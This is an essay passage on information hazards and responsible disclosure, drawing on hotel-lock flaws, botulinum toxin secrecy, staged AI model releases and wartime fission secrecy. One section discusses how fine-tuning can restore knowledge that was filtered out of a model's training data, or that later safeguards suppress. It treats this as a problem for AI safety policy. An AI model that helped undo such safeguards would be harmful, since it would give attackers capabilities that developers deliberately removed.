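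One objection is that choosing a rule does not make anyone else follow it. Suppose a careful team knows that a rival will publish a software flaw next week without telling the company that could fix it. If the team stays silent, users lose a week in which they could have protected themselves.

A rule for the whole field can allow for this. For example, it might permit early publication when a team has good evidence that a particular group is about to publish, and when publishing first would help defenders. Most people could accept that rule even if everyone followed it. It would not excuse a team that had only a general feeling that someone else would eventually make the same discovery.

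The unilateralist's curse gives another reason to distrust the argument. "Someone else will publish" implies that many people could, and in the model a larger group calls for more caution from each member. If many people have had the chance to publish something and none has, some of them may have decided against it for good reasons. (Or they may never have thought of it, or may have lacked the money, so their silence is only weak evidence.)

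The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced this problem in 1939, when he realised that splitting uranium atoms might set off an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, but at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he told his colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this started the British bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

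### Answering for someone else's misuse

If a scientist publishes a method in good faith and a terrorist uses it to kill people, the terrorist is to blame for the deaths. Philosophers disagree about how far the scientist is responsible too.

According to one tradition, a later wrongdoer's free choice limits the responsibility of anyone who acted earlier. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that when someone deliberately causes harm, people ordinarily treat that person's choice as the cause and do not trace the harm back to earlier acts. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife is not usually responsible for a stabbing.

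But the shopkeeper would be responsible if the customer had just announced a plan to stab someone. The stabber's choice would be just as free, but the shopkeeper could foresee the harm. In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003), the philosopher Heather Douglas applied the ordinary standards of recklessness and negligence to research. On her view, scientists have the same duty as everyone else to consider the harm they can foresee, and if they don't want to do this themselves, they have to accept oversight by people who will.

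In a 2014 paper on the dual-use problem, Thomas Douglas examined what he called *scientific isolationism*, the view that scientists may decide what to study and publish without judging how people are likely to use the results. The best argument for it is a division of moral labour, in which scientists produce knowledge and governments control its use. Douglas concluded that this argument supports only a very weak form of isolationism, which does little to settle real dual-use problems.

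Noyce and Evans rely on something like this division when they recommend regulating dangerous viruses rather than the techniques that could produce them. Canada, for instance, makes it a crime to possess smallpox. Such laws are useful, but the division works only if regulators understand the risk in time. The discoverer may at first be the only person who knows about it. The Canadian authorities may not have grasped the importance of the horsepox work even when they had the chance to review it.

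These positions can lead to different decisions. In the invented calculation for the mousepox paper, publication did more harm than good if it raised the probability of an attack by more than 1 in 10,000. A scientist who gave deaths from someone else's crime half the weight of accidental deaths would accept an increase of up to 1 in 5,000. One who gave them no weight would accept any increase.

Such a discount makes some sense when people are deciding how much to blame a scientist afterwards. It is much harder to defend when a journal or government is deciding what to allow, because victims of an attack lose as much as victims of an accident. The discount would also favour publication, since it gives less weight to the harms of releasing information but full weight to the harms of withholding a warning.

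### The biases of authors, rivals and officials

The model of the curse assumes that people want only the common good and are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, but real decision-makers often have something to gain.

Authors usually gain from publication. Lewis and colleagues observe that scientists seldom win tenure for papers they choose not to publish. Lederman told NPR that Tonix could not communicate with investors and partners without publishing. If regulators approved the vaccine, Tonix could also receive a voucher for faster review of a drug and sell the voucher, possibly for hundreds of millions of dollars. Evans said he would not profit personally from the vaccine, though he consulted for Tonix.

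Journals also benefit from important papers. "We at Nature are delighted," the journal's editor said in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* when the board changed its advice. Reviewers from the same field understand the science best, but they may know the authors and do similar work. Arturo Casadevall, the editor of another journal, doubted that scientific expertise enables an editor to judge how others might misuse a paper. He wanted a national board that editors could consult.

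Rivals may gain from a competitor's silence, but secrecy can also protect authors from rivals. In 2013 a team reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to stop. The team withheld the toxin's genetic sequence because of the danger, which also limited how many groups could work on a remedy. Other laboratories eventually received samples and found that the toxin was less novel than reported and that existing antitoxins worked against it. The team may have had good motives, but nobody else could check its assessment of the danger while it alone held the evidence.

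Officials have reasons to err towards either secrecy or publication. They may prefer secrecy because the public could blame them if an attack followed a release. But they may also be reluctant to say that their own agency paid for something too dangerous to publish. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both bird flu studies.

Adding people to a decision removes these biases only if the people have different interests. Five poxvirus researchers may all be enthusiastic about a poxvirus paper, while a security expert, a doctor and a competing scientist are more likely to notice what the others miss.

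### A named committee

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding when researchers may withhold part of their work because of an information hazard. Navaie designed it for AI safety research, but most of it could apply to other fields.

A committee meets for each proposed restriction. It includes at least the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert on the subject. The members have to complete and sign a form that covers five points:

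- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do
- whether redaction or controlled access could reduce the danger
- which level of disclosure the committee has chosen
- a date or condition for reconsidering the restriction.

If any of the five is missing, that is a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log then records the kinds of material withheld, the date for reconsideration and the names of the committee members. Anyone may challenge the decision, and a new committee hears the challenge. At least half of its members must have taken no part in the first decision.

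The date for reconsideration may be the most useful part. Without one, a restriction can continue because nobody has a reason to reopen the question, even after defenders have fixed the weakness or the information has become common knowledge. Written reasons also help a later committee see which of the original assumptions no longer hold.

The benefit of publishing the members' names is more doubtful. Navaie expects it to encourage careful reasoning, but a member who fears public blame for an attack may vote for secrecy whenever there is any doubt. Attackers could also use the public log to find the most interesting material, so its descriptions need to be vague. The lead researcher, who often has the most to gain, sits on the committee, which may have only three members. Navaie does not specify a voting rule, and under some rules a single member might be able to block a release or a restriction.

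Nobody has yet shown how well such committees would work. Navaie tested a related scoring system on eight published papers, but the test involved no decisions about withholding information.

The largest gap is that the committee meets only when someone proposes a restriction. This rule guards against unnecessary secrecy but not against the unilateralist's curse, because a researcher who wants to publish everything never has to consult the committee. The horsepox paper, for example, would have gone straight to a journal. A funder could close part of this gap by requiring the same five answers before it pays for risky work, when researchers have no finished result to defend and can still choose a safer experiment.

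## Choosing what to release, to whom and when

A committee that restricts a paper still has to decide what to publish instead. The authors can vary how much detail they release, who receives it and how long everyone else has to wait.

A result can be released at roughly four levels of detail. The bare *finding* is that something is possible or that a weakness exists. The *method* is how it works, and the *data* are specifics such as a genetic sequence. A working *tool* lets people use the result without understanding it.

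| Released | What defenders can do with it | What an attacker still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Take precautions, press for a repair | Work out the method |
| Method | Check their own systems, design a repair | Obtain the specifics and build something |
| Data | Test a remedy against the real thing | Put the data to use |
| Working tool | Test many systems quickly | Very little |

Which part of a work is most sensitive can vary. For a virus or toxin, the sequence may be more sensitive than the method, which any specialist knows. Authors can add material to a release as well as cut it. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that AI researchers put extra work into defensive tools and advice, and publish those more freely than the rest of their work.

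Researchers can share a finding with a single manufacturer, the whole world or any group in between. In *coordinated disclosure*, they tell those who can fix a weakness first and the public later. In *tiered access*, they give readers different amounts of detail according to who the readers are and what they need.

A delay can end on a fixed date or after an event, such as a repair becoming available. A fixed date puts pressure on a slow manufacturer. Waiting for the repair avoids exposing people too early but gives the manufacturer less reason to hurry.

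Lewis and colleagues would choose among these options by one aim, to disclose in the way that "maximally disadvantages bad actors versus good ones". Suppose that publishing the full method for defeating a lock would prevent 100 burglaries, because owners would replace the lock, but cause 60. A warning without the method would prevent 20 and cause 2. The warning has a much better ratio, preventing ten burglaries for each one it causes, but it would reduce burglaries by only 18 overall, while the full method would reduce them by 40. Someone who wants fewer burglaries should compare these net reductions rather than the ratios. Sending the full method only to registered owners might prevent 90 burglaries and cause 5, a net reduction of 85, so limiting who receives the information can achieve more than limiting its detail.

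Sometimes every option increases some risk. Lewis and colleagues count nature among the "bad actors" in the bird flu dispute, because withholding details of the mutations from terrorists also withholds them from people watching for a natural outbreak.

They also mention quieter methods, such as not drawing attention to a possible misuse, or writing in jargon that only professionals read easily. They warned in 2018 that these methods might stop working as the scientific literature became more accessible. Jargon is now a weak barrier, since anyone can use a language model to understand it.

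American policy makes partial publication awkward for biologists. Under a 1985 presidential directive, fundamental research is either open or classified. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, journals therefore cannot redact a worrying paper unless export controls apply. Editors have almost always published such papers in full, usually after asking for more about safety and security, and often with an editorial on the work's scientific value. Withholding details has mostly depended on authors volunteering to do so.

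### Three million hotel locks

In August 2022 a group of security researchers began to study Saflok, a brand of electronic lock common in hotels. By September they could open any room in a hotel with forged keycards, and they told the manufacturer, dormakaba. Their public account, *Unsaflok* (Wouters, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), reports that the flaw affected over three million locks in more than 13,000 properties across 131 countries.

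The group met the company at least 13 times, and the first hotels began upgrading in November 2023, 14 months after the report. The work is slow because hotels have to reprogram or replace every lock, reissue their keycards and update their front-desk systems. Some also have to change lifts, car parks and payment systems that use the same cards.

In March 2024 the researchers told the public that the flaw existed and roughly what it allowed. About 36% of the locks had been upgraded by then, which left some 1.9 million exposed. The researchers published no working demonstration because of the possible effect on hotels and guests, but said they would share more detail later. Even without the method, the warning was useful to guests, who learned, for example, that the deadbolt would not stop someone with a forged card but a door chain might. Security managers could read about the flaw in *Security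 Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Unlock Hotel Rooms*, published by ASIS, their professional association.

In 2012 another researcher, Cody Brocious, released everything at once. He had found a flaw in hotel locks made by Onity, which he said could open 10 million rooms. He presented it at a hacker conference and put the code for his lock-opening device on his website. Within weeks Aaron Cashatt, a waiter in Arizona with a drug habit and some skill in electronics, saw a television report about it. Pocket's *Inside an Epic Hotel Room Hacking Spree*, a reprint of a WIRED article, recounts that he found the code and a tutorial within days and built his own device. By June 2013 police thought he had committed 78 hotel burglaries.

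Cashatt was in the capability band because he could follow instructions, but there is no sign that he could have found the flaw himself. He got the idea from the television report and the means from the website.

Brocious's release helped defenders less than he might have hoped. Onity had no way to update its locks and at first expected hotels to pay $25 or more per lock for new circuit boards. Many hotels refused or never heard about the problem. The company later sent out free plastic plugs, which Cashatt learned to remove. One hotel operator did say it had learned of the flaw from the press, according to the ACLU's *Hotel Lock Security Vulnerability is Reminder of Government's Ambiguous Role*. But that operator needed only to know about the flaw, which Brocious could have publicized without releasing the code.

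### Comparing ways to disclose the flaw

A rough model shows what the Saflok researchers' choice depended on. It measures exposure in lock-months, each equal to one lock left unrepaired for one month. Up to March 2024, the figures follow the real timetable. Three million locks went unrepaired for 14 months, and 36% of them were then upgraded over four months, at an assumed even pace. The total is about 52 million lock-months.

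The remaining figures are assumptions:

- After a public announcement in March 2024, hotels repair the other 1.92 million locks evenly over 24 months, which adds 23 million lock-months.
- If the researchers stay silent, the same repairs take 48 months and add 46 million.
- If they go public at once, in September 2022, the company hurries. Repairs start after 10 months and take 24 more, for a total of 66 million.
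- Each month, burglars use the flaw 0.1 times per million unrepaired locks while it is secret, 0.3 times after a bare warning, and 3 times once the full method is out.

With all three million locks exposed, the last rate means nine break-ins a month, or slightly more than one Cashatt.

| Choice | Break-ins if burglars do not already have the method | Break-ins if they do |
|---|---|---|
| Full method at once | 198 | 198 |
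| Warning at once, no method | 20 | 198 |
| Full method after 18 months | 74 | 225 |
| Warning after 18 months, no method | 12 | 225 |
| Silence | 10 | 294 |

The second column applies the rate of 3 throughout because the burglars already know what would be disclosed. Only the speed of repair then matters, so going public at once is best and silence is worst. In the first column, silence is best and immediate full release is worst.

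So the result depends mostly on whether burglars already have the method. With these numbers, an immediate warning is better than one after 18 months if the chance that burglars have the method is above about 22%. Releasing the full method immediately is better than releasing it after 18 months only if that chance is above 82%.

There is little evidence on that point. The researchers knew of no real attacks, and dormakaba's *Saflok systems (System 6000™, Ambiance™, and Community™)* reports none either. But the company had sold vulnerable locks since 1988, and the researchers warned that a lock's records might link a forged card's entry to the wrong card or employee. When Cashatt began robbing hotels, some managers suspected their own staff. So a hotel could be burgled this way and never learn how the thief got in.

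The narrow gap between a late warning and silence depends on another guess, that a warning triples the break-ins per exposed lock and halves the remaining repair time. If a warning only doubled the break-ins, the two options would tie.

Supporters of full disclosure could object that companies ignore vague warnings, so releasing the method would speed up repairs more than the model allows. But if burglars do not already have the method, releasing it at once does as well as an immediate warning only if it cuts exposure to a tenth. The Onity case gives little reason to expect such a large effect, because even working code on a public website did not persuade the company to pay for proper repairs.

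Schneier (2024), in *Security Vulnerability in Saflok's RFID-Based Keycard Locks*, guessed that the weakness would be permanent in many of the locks. In the model, leaving 300,000 locks in use unrepaired for ten years would lead to 108 additional break-ins if the method were public, and 11 if only a warning were issued. Waiting longer to release the method does not protect guests whose locks are never repaired.

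### How long a redaction lasts

Burglars may also reconstruct the missing method themselves, a possibility the model leaves out. Several people had worked out one component of the Saflok system over the years, and somebody published it after the researchers had reported the flaw to dormakaba. Wouters and colleagues explained that this component was not enough for the whole attack, but its publication left attackers with less to work out.

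The researchers then gave a fuller account at DEF CON, a hacker conference, in August 2024, five months after the first public warning. DEF CON's *Unsaflok* (2024) lists a 45-minute talk on how they found the vulnerabilities. A year later, other people presented a follow-up on parts of the system that the first talk had left out. DEF CON's *Hacking Hotel Locks; The Saflok Vulnerabilities Expanded* describes it as another example of why security products should not depend on obscurity.

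If a usable method had reached burglars after five months, the expected number of break-ins under the model's late warning would rise from 12 to about 51, still fewer than the 74 expected from releasing the method in March. A redaction that fails early can be worth having if people make repairs before it fails, so a publisher needs a rough estimate of how long it will hold.

A publisher can estimate how long leaving out details would delay an attacker by giving the shortened version to a capable person who has not seen the rest and timing how long they take to fill the gap. After publication, if other people's papers, talks or programs supply the missing parts, that is a sign that the omission is failing. The publisher can then release whatever would help defenders earlier than planned, since attackers may soon have the rest.

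Deciding whether to disclose a weakness is harder when the manufacturer will not repair it. At DEF CON in 2025, two researchers, Omo and Rowley, disclosed two weaknesses in electronic safe locks made by Securam. According to Schneier (2025), in *Hacking Electronic Safes*, the company planned to update new locks by the end of the year but not to fix any it had already sold. If the researchers had waited for a repair, they would never have warned existing owners. They issued a public warning and tried to leave out details that would let others repeat the attack. They gave their talk only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had provided free legal help.

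A researcher who tells a manufacturer or a government first also assumes that it wants the weakness fixed. The ACLU points out that intelligence agencies have uses for vulnerable locks. In 2010 the killers of a Hamas official in Dubai apparently reprogrammed his hotel room lock. A government agency that learns of a flaw may therefore have a reason to leave it unfixed, and a researcher who tells only that agency may never see it fixed.

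### Botulinum toxin H

In 2013, a team led by Stephen Arnon, a public health researcher in California, withheld the sequence of a botulinum toxin that seemed to resist existing antitoxins. The toxin appeared to be the first new type in almost half a century. Two experts who commented at the time knew of no earlier case of life scientists voluntarily withholding results for security reasons, according to CIDRAP News' *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*.

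The journal agreed because nobody had yet developed an antitoxin. The restriction was meant to be temporary, but it slowed the antitoxin research needed to end it. Arnon's team made its own antitoxin in rabbits. It protected mice but was fairly weak.

The plan was for trusted defenders to have access. When NPR asked whether people developing countermeasures would get the information, David Hooper, who had handled the journal's side of the decision, said "That was our understanding, yes" (*Why Scientists Held Back Details On A Unique Botulinum Toxin*, 2014). But some of the most obvious defenders waited years. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention first asked for the strain in 2011 and received it in January 2014, according to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014). A scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute told NPR that having the information at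 least two years earlier would have given the institute's work a head start.

The alarm faded once other laboratories could run their own tests. In GBH's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014), Robert Tauxe of the CDC explained that the toxin was a natural hybrid of two known types, and that the immune system recognises the part that comes from one of them. According to CIDRAP News' *Study*, the discovery that an existing antitoxin worked made the researchers more comfortable about releasing the sequence.

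The team did not know in 2013 that the antitoxin would work, so judging the original decision only by this outcome would be unfair. But sharing the strain with the CDC would have been right either way. The country would have needed several laboratories working on a remedy if the toxin had resisted every antitoxin, and otherwise they would have learned sooner that it did not.

The mistake was to treat withholding the sequence from the public and withholding the strain from a national public health agency as one decision. Leaving a sequence out of a public database keeps it from strangers, and the microbiologist Paul Keim defended that kind of redaction when vetted colleagues can still get the material. Withholding a strain from the agency mainly delays the people working on defences. Lewis and colleagues think the case favoured at least limited disclosure, partly because the worst outcome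 looked more like a new terrorist weapon than a global catastrophe.

Delays in answering requests were an early sign that the access plan was failing, and anyone could have counted them in 2012 without knowing whether the toxin was dangerous. A second sign was that only one group had measured the danger that justified the secrecy. Ronald Atlas, a bioweapons expert who supported the decision, worried about making a habit of it because biologists need to repeat each other's work. Repeating the work corrected the error in this case.

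### An outside gatekeeper

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tried a more formal kind of tiered access with *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. The paper, published in *Science*, examined whether the software that companies use to check DNA orders for dangerous sequences could handle proteins designed by AI. The team, led by Microsoft, had worked privately with screening providers on improving the software before it published.

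Anyone can read the paper, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit, holds the sensitive data and methods. Researchers who want them give their identity, institution and intended use, and a group of biosecurity experts reviews the request. The material is divided into tiers by hazard. Successful applicants sign an agreement for their tier, promising, among other things, not to pass the material on.

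The arrangement avoids some of the trouble over the botulinum strain because the authors do not decide which of their rivals may check their work. The terms also provide for releasing material that stops being hazardous and for a successor if the nonprofit closes. Microsoft gave money to keep the service running.

Vetting can still exclude useful people. Suppose 1,000 people apply and five mean harm. If reviewers stop four of the five but wrongly refuse one in ten of the others, they turn away about 100 defenders to stop four attackers. That is worthwhile only if an average attacker would do more than 25 times as much harm as an average defender would do good. This may well be true for a deadly pathogen, but it often isn't for a software flaw. The fifth attacker gets in, and could pass everything to the other four.

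Reviewers will find it easiest to approve applicants from institutions they know. A capable scientist at a small laboratory in a poor country may look riskier on paper than a disloyal employee of a famous one. The organization controlling access could make such errors visible by publishing the number of requests and refusals, the waiting times, and where the refused applicants work.

Assessments of AI risk need similar arrangements, because a detailed account of how an AI system could help with an attack partly describes the attack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, lists "transparent and tiered disclosure" among the conditions for progress. For example, a regulator might see every step of an assessment, while the public sees the conclusions and main assumptions.

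### Staged release of AI models

An AI company can let people use a model over the internet without releasing its *weights*, the numbers set during training that make the model work. The company can then refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. It has no such control over copies that people have downloaded.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 began the public debate about these choices. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2, a text generator that is primitive by today's standards, to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It released a small version in February and larger ones in stages, calling this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security.

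In August two master's students at Brown University published their own copy of the largest version to prove that withholding it was futile, because an attacker could build one too. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often wait only about a month, while OpenAI was taking several. The copy showed that skilled people could rebuild the model, but not that most would-be propagandists could. Publishing it also meant that propagandists no longer had to rebuild the model themselves.

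The comparison with software also fails because OpenAI had no patch to write. Its delay could at best give researchers time to study misuse and detection. After August the delay protected very little, since anyone could download the students' copy. OpenAI released its own largest version more than two months later, in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse.

### Claude Mythos Preview

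In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than its predecessors. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could secure their software. This resembles coordinated disclosure, except that the defenders got early use of a tool that helps with many flaws instead of a report on one.

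Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that Mythos' ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. These findings strengthen the case for keeping the model from attackers, who benefit from exploiting flaws. They also weaken the claim that early access greatly helped defenders, who first need to find the flaws, although a working exploit can show them which repairs are urgent.

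On June 9 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards send some requests to a weaker model. The selected organisations therefore had about two months before other people got a more guarded model of this class. That is enough time to repair many websites, but at the pace of the Saflok repairs, only about 18% of a set of hotel locks would be repaired in the two months after a fix became available.

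A list of selected organisations also leaves people out. A lone volunteer who maintains a small program used by thousands of companies might benefit as much as a bank, but is less likely to be noticed. Safeguards on the general model can also shut out legitimate users, because a request to test one's own software may look like a request to attack someone else's. The number of refused requests that turn out to be legitimate is one measure of this problem.

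### Taking knowledge out of training

Another option is to publish a model but remove dangerous material from its training data. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, it said it had done this with cyberattack material. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

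The removal reduced the model's new ability but left most of it in place. The score still rose by 48 points over the previous model, about 83% of the 57.5-point rise it would have had without the removal. Equivalently, the removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. If an attack needed five steps in a row, each as hard as a typical test task, the chance of completing all five on the first try would fall from 61% to 35%. The drop would be much smaller for an attacker who could retry failed steps.

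The weights became public on November 4. From then on, anyone with enough computing power could train the model further on the material Moonshot had removed.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how well this kind of filtering withstands such retraining. They trained several small, 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, with no measurable loss on unrelated subjects.

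The researchers then trained the filtered models on text about biological threats, as an attacker might. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million *tokens*, the word fragments that language models read. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, failed with less than a tenth as much retraining. A likely reason is that those safeguards only suppress knowledge the model still contains, so a little retraining can restore it, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject from the beginning.

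Filtering may work less well for hacking than for biology because hacking draws on programming skills that developers want models to keep. Finding and repairing a bug takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting one. Moonshot's scores fit this explanation, but they come from a single model and test, and the two projects differed in many other ways. The biology result also may not hold for the largest models, which might infer some of the missing facts from the remaining data.

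*Deep Ignorance* found that a filtered model could still use the missing information when the researchers gave it to the model, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore works best against people who lack the information and do not know where to look, and does little to stop someone who already has the right document and wants help understanding it.

The same gap affects vaccine scientists, who may have good reason to want an unfiltered model. A developer could keep one on its own servers for vetted users and publish only the filtered weights. Before publishing them, it would have to try to restore the missing knowledge with at least as much data and computing power as a determined attacker could obtain, because it could no longer withhold the weights if a later test succeeded.

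## Keeping knowledge secret and the ways this fails

Every partial release leaves out something that someone then has to keep secret. Secrecy can fail through a leak, but it can also fail without one, because an opponent may learn something useful just from noticing that there is a secret.

### How attention helps an attacker

An attacker looking for the best way to do harm faces what Bostrom calls a "vast search task". Suppose an attacker can think of 100 ways to cause a disaster, only five of which would work, and needs six months to try each one. An attacker who tries them in random order will need about 17 attempts on average to reach one that works, or more than eight years. Now suppose officials and journalists keep discussing ten of the 100, including three of the five that work. An attacker who tries only those ten needs fewer than three attempts on average, or about 16 months.

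The effect is larger for an attacker with limited patience. An attacker who gives up after two years has time for four attempts. The chance that at least one works is 19% without the public discussion and 83% with it, even though nobody has disclosed a method. If the experts are wrong and none of the ten works, an attacker who trusts them wastes five years.

Hiding information can also suggest to attackers that it is useful. Suppose one paper in 1,000 would help an attacker, and censors suppress 80% of the dangerous papers and 1% of the harmless ones. An attacker who learns that the censors suppressed a particular paper should raise their estimate of the chance that it is useful from 0.1% to about 7%. If the censors suppressed 20% of the harmless papers instead, the estimate would rise only to 0.4%. Suppressing more harmless papers therefore reveals less about each suppressed paper, but it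 withholds far more harmless knowledge.

This signal depends on the attacker noticing the suppression, and a public fight makes that likely. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Boyd (2011), in *Protecting Sensitive Information*, describes how the Pentagon bought and destroyed 9,500 copies of *Operation Dark Heart*, an intelligence officer's memoir of Afghanistan, in 2010. Dozens of advance copies were already circulating, so anyone who had one could compare it with the censored second printing and see what the Pentagon wanted to hide. The censored version went to the top of Amazon's bestseller list.

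There is good evidence that terrorists read what their enemies publish. Boyd cites a captured al-Qaeda manual, according to which public sources can supply at least 80% of the information needed about an enemy. In 2010 an al-Qaeda affiliate referred to an American government report on cargo inspection in its account of its attempt to blow up two cargo planes. But this doesn't show that terrorists choose weapons because of the weaknesses they read about.

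### Al-Qaeda and the American alarm

Leitenberg (2009) makes a stronger claim about al-Qaeda than Lewis and colleagues did. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*, he writes that overheated discussion of bioterrorism in the United States "specifically provoked" the group's efforts to obtain biological weapons.

The main evidence is a message of April 15, 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, then Osama bin Laden's deputy, to al-Qaeda's military chief, Muhammad Atef. Al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were easy to make. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* says that a Wall Street Journal reporter found the message after buying two computers in Kabul, which the seller claimed had come from Atef's office. Taipei Times (2002) reported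 that an American intelligence official confirmed that al-Qaeda had apparently used one of the computers.

This evidence is unusually direct because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to invent the story. He did not say which warnings he meant. One candidate is a television appearance in November 1997, when the American defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. A photograph of Cohen with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

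But al-Qaeda was interested in weapons of mass destruction before the message. It had a committee on such weapons in the early 1990s, and Harmouch (2025) reports in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* that it paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan that decade. In 1998 bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. According to Long War Journal (2005), a weapons maker known as Abu Khabab was also working before April 1999, alone or for an Egyptian group. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced al-Qaeda's interest to Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway.

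These accounts fit together if al-Qaeda already wanted to kill large numbers of people and the American alarm turned some of its effort towards germs. That is a narrower claim than "provoked". It also leaves open how long the group would have taken to think of germs without the alarm, given the publicity about Aum.

The warnings may have misled al-Qaeda as well as attracting it. If its leaders believed that such weapons were easy to make, that would help explain why they budgeted only $2,000 to $4,000 for the project. The first scientist they recruited failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and the American-led invasion interrupted the work of the second. Leitenberg calls the work "incompetent in the extreme". Harmouch, a security consultant who is much more alarmed, credits American pressure for the lack of a successful attack. Either way, exaggerating how easy a weapon is to make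 would be a risky way to trap terrorists, because some persist after failing, as Aum did.

### Japan, Iraq and the cases nobody counts

The evidence that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 inspired Japan's programme is much weaker. In *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* (2005), Tsuneishi, a leading specialist, tells a similar story about Ishii Shiro, the army doctor who ran the programme, but introduces it with "It is said that" and gives no source.

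The timing does little to strengthen the story. Ishii set up his laboratory in Tokyo in 1932, seven years after the Protocol, following two years of visits to American and European research facilities where he could have formed his opinion. The clause on germ weapons was also weak evidence of what the great powers believed, because Poland had insisted on adding it, according to The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025). Ishii might still have drawn the conclusion from the treaty, or used it as a convenient argument to persuade his superiors.

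Even if the story is true, it does not show that the treaty was a mistake. The Protocol banned the use of these weapons in war but not their possession. Zanders (2025) argues in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that it still made chemical and germ warfare illegitimate, which prepared the way for later treaties to eliminate both. Diplomats could hardly have achieved this without mentioning the weapons.

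Boyd adds a third example, from 1975, when the Sunday Times reported that the British patent office had allowed publication of the formula for a nerve agent. Officials hurried to remove the documents from public libraries. The information had been available in several countries for years, but a patent agent said that an amateur could not have found the right document without the newspaper's help. Boyd cites the weapons analyst Geoffrey Forden for the claim that the article set off Iraq's nerve gas programme. But according to the Iraq Survey Group, which investigated the country's weapons after the 2003 invasion, Iraq began trying to make chemical weapons in 1971, so the article may have given an existing programme a new direction.

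People tend to remember warnings that an attacker apparently followed and forget the rest. Boyd, who favours more restraint, concedes that analysts had identified countless vulnerable targets since September 2001 that terrorists had not exploited. Two snipers killed ten people around Washington in October 2002 using a method that anyone could copy, but nobody had copied it eight years later. Publicity can draw attackers' attention to an idea, but these cases cannot show how often it changes what attackers do.

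### Fission, 1939 and 1940

Physicists faced the same difficulty before the Second World War, when they tried to hide an idea that several laboratories were already pursuing. News that uranium atoms could split reached the United States in January 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had thought of a nuclear chain reaction years earlier and assigned a patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He now realised that a bomb might be possible if each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others.

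On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose laboratory in Paris was likely to look for those neutrons, and suggested that physicists might agree not to publish such results. Joliot-Curie's team found the neutrons and announced them in Nature in March. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, had also found them but asked the Physical Review to hold their papers. Szilard's allies also contacted British physicists, who expected British journals to cooperate.

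In April Joliot-Curie and his colleagues rejected the proposed pact of silence. They called it reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported related work. The Columbia group then published as well. Such a pact needs every capable laboratory to join, so one refusal made the others' restraint pointless.

In its next paper, on April 22, the Paris team estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The estimate was too high, but it made a chain reaction look likely. Two days later Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, chemists in Hamburg, wrote to the German war office that an enormously powerful explosive might be possible. British physicists also alerted their government that spring. Publication helped to start work on both sides of the coming war. But German physicists could pursue the subject independently, and one of them, Siegfried Flügge,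 published a discussion of chain reactions in June. Silence in Paris and New York might have delayed German work by only a few months.

Voluntary censorship worked better after the war began. In the spring of 1940 Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. That June the Physical Review published a report of the American discovery of a new element made from uranium, and British physicists protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then organised a system in which editors sent sensitive papers to a committee and authors agreed to delay publication. Journals could record the date they received a paper, so that its authors would get credit for the discovery when the paper appeared after the war.

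Boyd presents the physicists' wartime restraint as a model of civic duty. The physicists had some unusual advantages, including a common enemy and a small number of journals. Joliot-Curie's refusal shows how differently scientists behaved a year earlier, before the war united them.

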